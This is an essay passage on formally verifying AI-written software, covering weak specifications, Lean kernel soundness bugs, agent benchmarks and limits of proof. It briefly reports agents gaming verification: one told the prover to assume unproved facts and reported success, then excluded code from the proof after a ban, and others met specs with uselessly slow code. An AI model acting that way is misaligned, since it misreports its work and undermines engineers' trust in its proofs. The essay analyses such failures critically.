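With the two missing lines in place, the proof needs only two cases. If the account is revoked, the function rejects the change and the status stays the same. If it isn't revoked, the rule doesn't apply. Every possible account falls under one of these cases, so nobody has to test them one by one. For a function this simple, a single test with a revoked account would have been nearly as good. Proof is more useful when a fault appears only for rare combinations of inputs.

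But suppose nobody thinks of revocation. An agent working from the engineer's one-line request might write this specification:

1. If m is not the contractor's manager, the account stays as it was.
2. If d is not in the future, the account stays as it was.
3. Otherwise, the end date becomes d and the status becomes "active".

The faulty function satisfies all three rules, and this is easy to prove. The company could truthfully tell its customer that it had proved the function correct against its specification, but the function would still reopen revoked accounts, as the third rule requires.

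If someone later added the revocation rule to this list, no function could satisfy all four rules. For a revoked account with the right manager and a future date, the third rule requires the status "active" and the revocation rule forbids it. An agent could prove that the rules conflict, and a person would then have to decide which one to change. Formal verification is good at exposing such conflicts, but only between rules that somebody has written down.

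### What the proof depends on

In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, argues that people can completely audit a kernel of a few thousand lines, and then don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) adds that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again.

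Lean's kernel has had bugs, however. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an independently written checker didn't have this bug, but Kumar had shown how one false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in that checker.

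In September, the developers closed three more routes to a false proof, all found by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. According to the notes for that version of Lean (2026), the second checker had also accepted one of these proofs, so two checkers can share a fault, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. All three routes needed a deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake is very unlikely to get through, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might come across such an input. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a disputed wager that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both AI and people.

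Agents also have simpler ways to cheat. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software and prove properties of it. Early on, an agent that couldn't prove some required facts told the prover to assume them, then reported success. When Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

A person who relies on an agent's proof can leave the proof itself unread, but should read the statement it proves and its axioms, which are facts the proof takes for granted. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) checks that an agent has not altered the statement it was supposed to prove or added new axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) "proved" the theorem in a few lines by exploiting a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. The checker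 accepted the proof, but the list of axioms showed that it depended on trusting the compiler.

A proof is also about a mathematical model of the program, which has to match what the computer runs. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that a language model may change a program's meaning when translating it into Lean, and uses a mechanical translator instead. Most projects then rely on an ordinary compiler to turn the proved source code into machine instructions.

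### The record of verified software

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. Yang and colleagues used random testing to look for faults in C compilers, including CompCert, and found some in every compiler they tried. In CompCert, they found bugs in the unverified front end, which first reads the program, but none in the verified optimisation stages.

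In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers work together. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that send messages or store files. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

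These projects were too expensive for most companies to copy. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line of code, and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann notes that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them.

Large companies used formal verification where a fault would be disastrous. In May 2026, Apple published proofs for new encryption code in a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. The work exposed a missing step that could have produced wrong results in rare cases, and Apple says its conventional tests would not have caught it. The proofs took more than 50,000 steps and considerable expertise, and Apple doesn't attribute any of the work to AI.

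### Proofs that agents write

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. On the easier task of verifying Dafny programs, the best results had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

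Most such benchmarks use single functions, but *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 programs made of several parts, with 2,705 specifications in all. The agents had 90 minutes per program to write both the code and the proofs. The best, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 programs. Ye and colleagues count only complete programs as solved because the code may violate any specification left unproved. More capable models have come out since, so today's agents would probably do better.

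The agents struggled most with rules that involve many parts of a program at once. The access company needs a proof of such a rule, that no sequence of actions except a deliberate reinstatement ever makes a revoked account active. Proving that one function leaves revoked accounts closed isn't enough, because if another function can change "revoked" to "expired", a manager could then extend the account.

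AI-assisted proofs have also reached real products. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, published in July 2026, describes complete proofs for two cryptographic algorithms in test versions of Windows. Agents write proofs and help draft specifications, and people review the specifications and the statements to be proved.

Philipp's agents also wrote the software, including programs for encryption, secure connections and chat. A verification tool confirmed 49,280 facts about roughly 78,000 lines of code, including a small part that people had written. One component took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but this rests on that single comparison. For most components, the proofs show only that the code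 avoids errors such as reading outside an array, not that it computes the right result.

One of the programs that agents have written and verified is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes, an outsider to the project, describes having another agent attack it with about 106 million automated trials. They exposed no memory faults in the program's own code. The agent did find a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a serious memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. As with CompCert, the bugs were outside the proofs.

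Mathematics shows most clearly how much easier proofs are becoming to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines, 65 times as many as seL4's, and used about six billion tokens (pieces of text) of model output. In a smaller experiment, agents on three personal subscriptions formalised another well-known theorem in three days. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the Fermat proof "hardly caused a stir".

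If agents can do this, the labour of writing proofs will soon stop being the main reason not to verify ordinary software. But software is harder to verify than the line counts suggest. Unlike a proved theorem, a program may change many times a day, and each change can break its proofs, which Microsoft uses agents to repair. Software may also lack an agreed statement to prove, as the access company's did. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, which mathematicians had agreed on for centuries and which a program could compare with the standard version.

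### Reading specifications in place of code

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that engineers no longer need to inspect the code or the proof, only whether the specification captures what they intended. The case for this has three premises:

1. A specification is shorter than the code.
2. People can judge whether a specification captures what they want.
3. A machine-checked proof guarantees that the code meets the specification, which takes care of everything else.
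4. Therefore people can read the specification in place of the code.

Kleppmann compares this to the way programmers stopped reading machine code. The comparison works better for specifications than for requests in English, because a formal specification has only one meaning.

The first premise, about length, holds best for code that is long because it has to be fast. Microsoft's specification of one algorithm follows the published standard loop by loop, while the Rust code also needs different versions for different processors. As a shortcut in such cases, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having an AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result.

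The access software, by contrast, is long mostly because the business has many rules, and a full specification would have to include them all. The three rules above are about as long as the function they describe. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) lists the size and complexity of specifications among the limits of current verification tools. A company could read only the short specifications for its most dangerous rules, but then the proof would cover only those rules.

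Even specialists approve specifications that are wrong or too weak. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in their benchmark, but still found errors later when agents proved that some specifications could not be right. De Moura presents a theorem that, for data under a gigabyte, decompressing the output of the agents' version of zlib returns the original. The theorem is too weak to fully describe a compression program, though it looks complete, because two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The agents had also run the library's existing tests, which would presumably have caught such functions.

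One of Philipp's examples is closer to the revived account. An agent put two values in the wrong order when deriving the keys for SSH, a standard for secure connections. The agent proved every required fact, but nobody had specified the order of the values, so the proofs did not cover it. The first exchange of messages worked, and the fault appeared only when the program had to decrypt a message from OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the standard.

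Proponents reply that AI can help people judge specifications. De Moura expects models to explain them in plain language, and Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. That seems right for a rule like the one about revoked accounts, which a manager can understand without knowing formal logic. De Moura also argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions. This works when an assumption conflicts with the code or with another rule, but the assumption that every closed account had merely expired conflicted with neither.

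A better reply is that an agent can draw up a specification from the finished code and ask whether it is what people want. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which reports on a discussion among researchers, expects developers to spend more of their time judging specifications that agents have inferred in this way. For the access function, the agent could list every status an account can have and prove what a valid extension does to each:

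| Status before | Status after |
|---|---|
| Active | Active |
| Expired | Active |
| Revoked | Active |

Someone who deals with dismissed contractors would probably object to the last row, even if they had never written down the rule and couldn't read the code. Because of the proof, they could trust that the table was accurate. But a table for the whole product might have thousands of rows, and a tired reader could miss the one that was wrong, just as a reviewer can miss a faulty line of code.

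The third premise fails for anything outside the specification or the model of the program. Philipp found that no proof could establish whether the chat program's screens were smooth and pleasant to look at, so a person had to try them.

A program that gives the right answer may also let an attacker work out a secret key, because it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. Philipp tested for such differences with separate tools, and de Moura expects specialised languages to make their absence provable. Ordinary speed is also easy to forget when writing a specification. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfied a specification with code too slow to be useful, because the benchmark set no limit on running time.

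Outside services are harder to verify. The access function saves each account to a database, and a proof would have to assume that the database stores what it receives. The company can write that assumption down and test it, but it can't prove anything about a service whose code it doesn't have. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were at boundaries like this.

De Moura responds to such gaps by noting that code review misses faults too. Heartbleed, a fault in a widely used encryption library, went undetected through two years of code review. That is a fair reason to prefer proof for the rules a company has stated, and to verify more of the software underneath, but it doesn't help with rules that nobody stated.

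**Specifications that agents write.** People can also delegate the specification to agents. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a code base, write specifications and prove them with almost no human work. The agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three real programs and found bugs in a drone autopilot, so even specifications that no one asked for can be useful. They are a weaker basis for releasing software, because an agent that misunderstood the request can write the same mistake into both the code and the specification.

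The risk is smaller when the specification can be compared with a source outside the agent. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* automatically generated specifications for translating 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean, and AI models produced verified translations of 97 per cent of the statements without help. The original text defined what counted as correct. Philipp similarly wants standards bodies to publish specifications that computers can check. A new feature at the access company has no such original, so its specification has to come from somebody who knows the customers. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn an informal description into a faithful specification, but an agent cannot faithfully specify a rule that the description omits.

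### What proof takes over from reading

A proof is much better than a human reader at ruling out faults that break a stated rule, because it covers every input the rule covers and checking it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It is also far better evidence than a reviewer's approval, because a customer's own experts can rerun the checker. That would show them that the code meets the specification, but not whether anyone at the company had read the specification or thought about what was missing from it.

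Few people would learn much about a program from reading its proof. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent typically wrote about 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof for each program. The specification is more useful to readers. Microsoft turns its theorems into web pages that list what each function requires and guarantees, so its developers can see what the proofs cover without opening Lean. Developers who read these pages get some of the knowledge they used to get from code review.

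A proof also doesn't make anyone careful about what the product is for. Philipp, whose agents wrote nearly all of the code, still holds that engineers are accountable for what the agents generate and must be able to read and explain it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* would excuse them from reading the code. Someone who knew why a dismissed contractor's account must stay closed could have found the fault at the access company by reading either the function or the table of statuses. The company should therefore have someone with that knowledge approve the specification, with a note of which parts of the software the proof doesn't cover.
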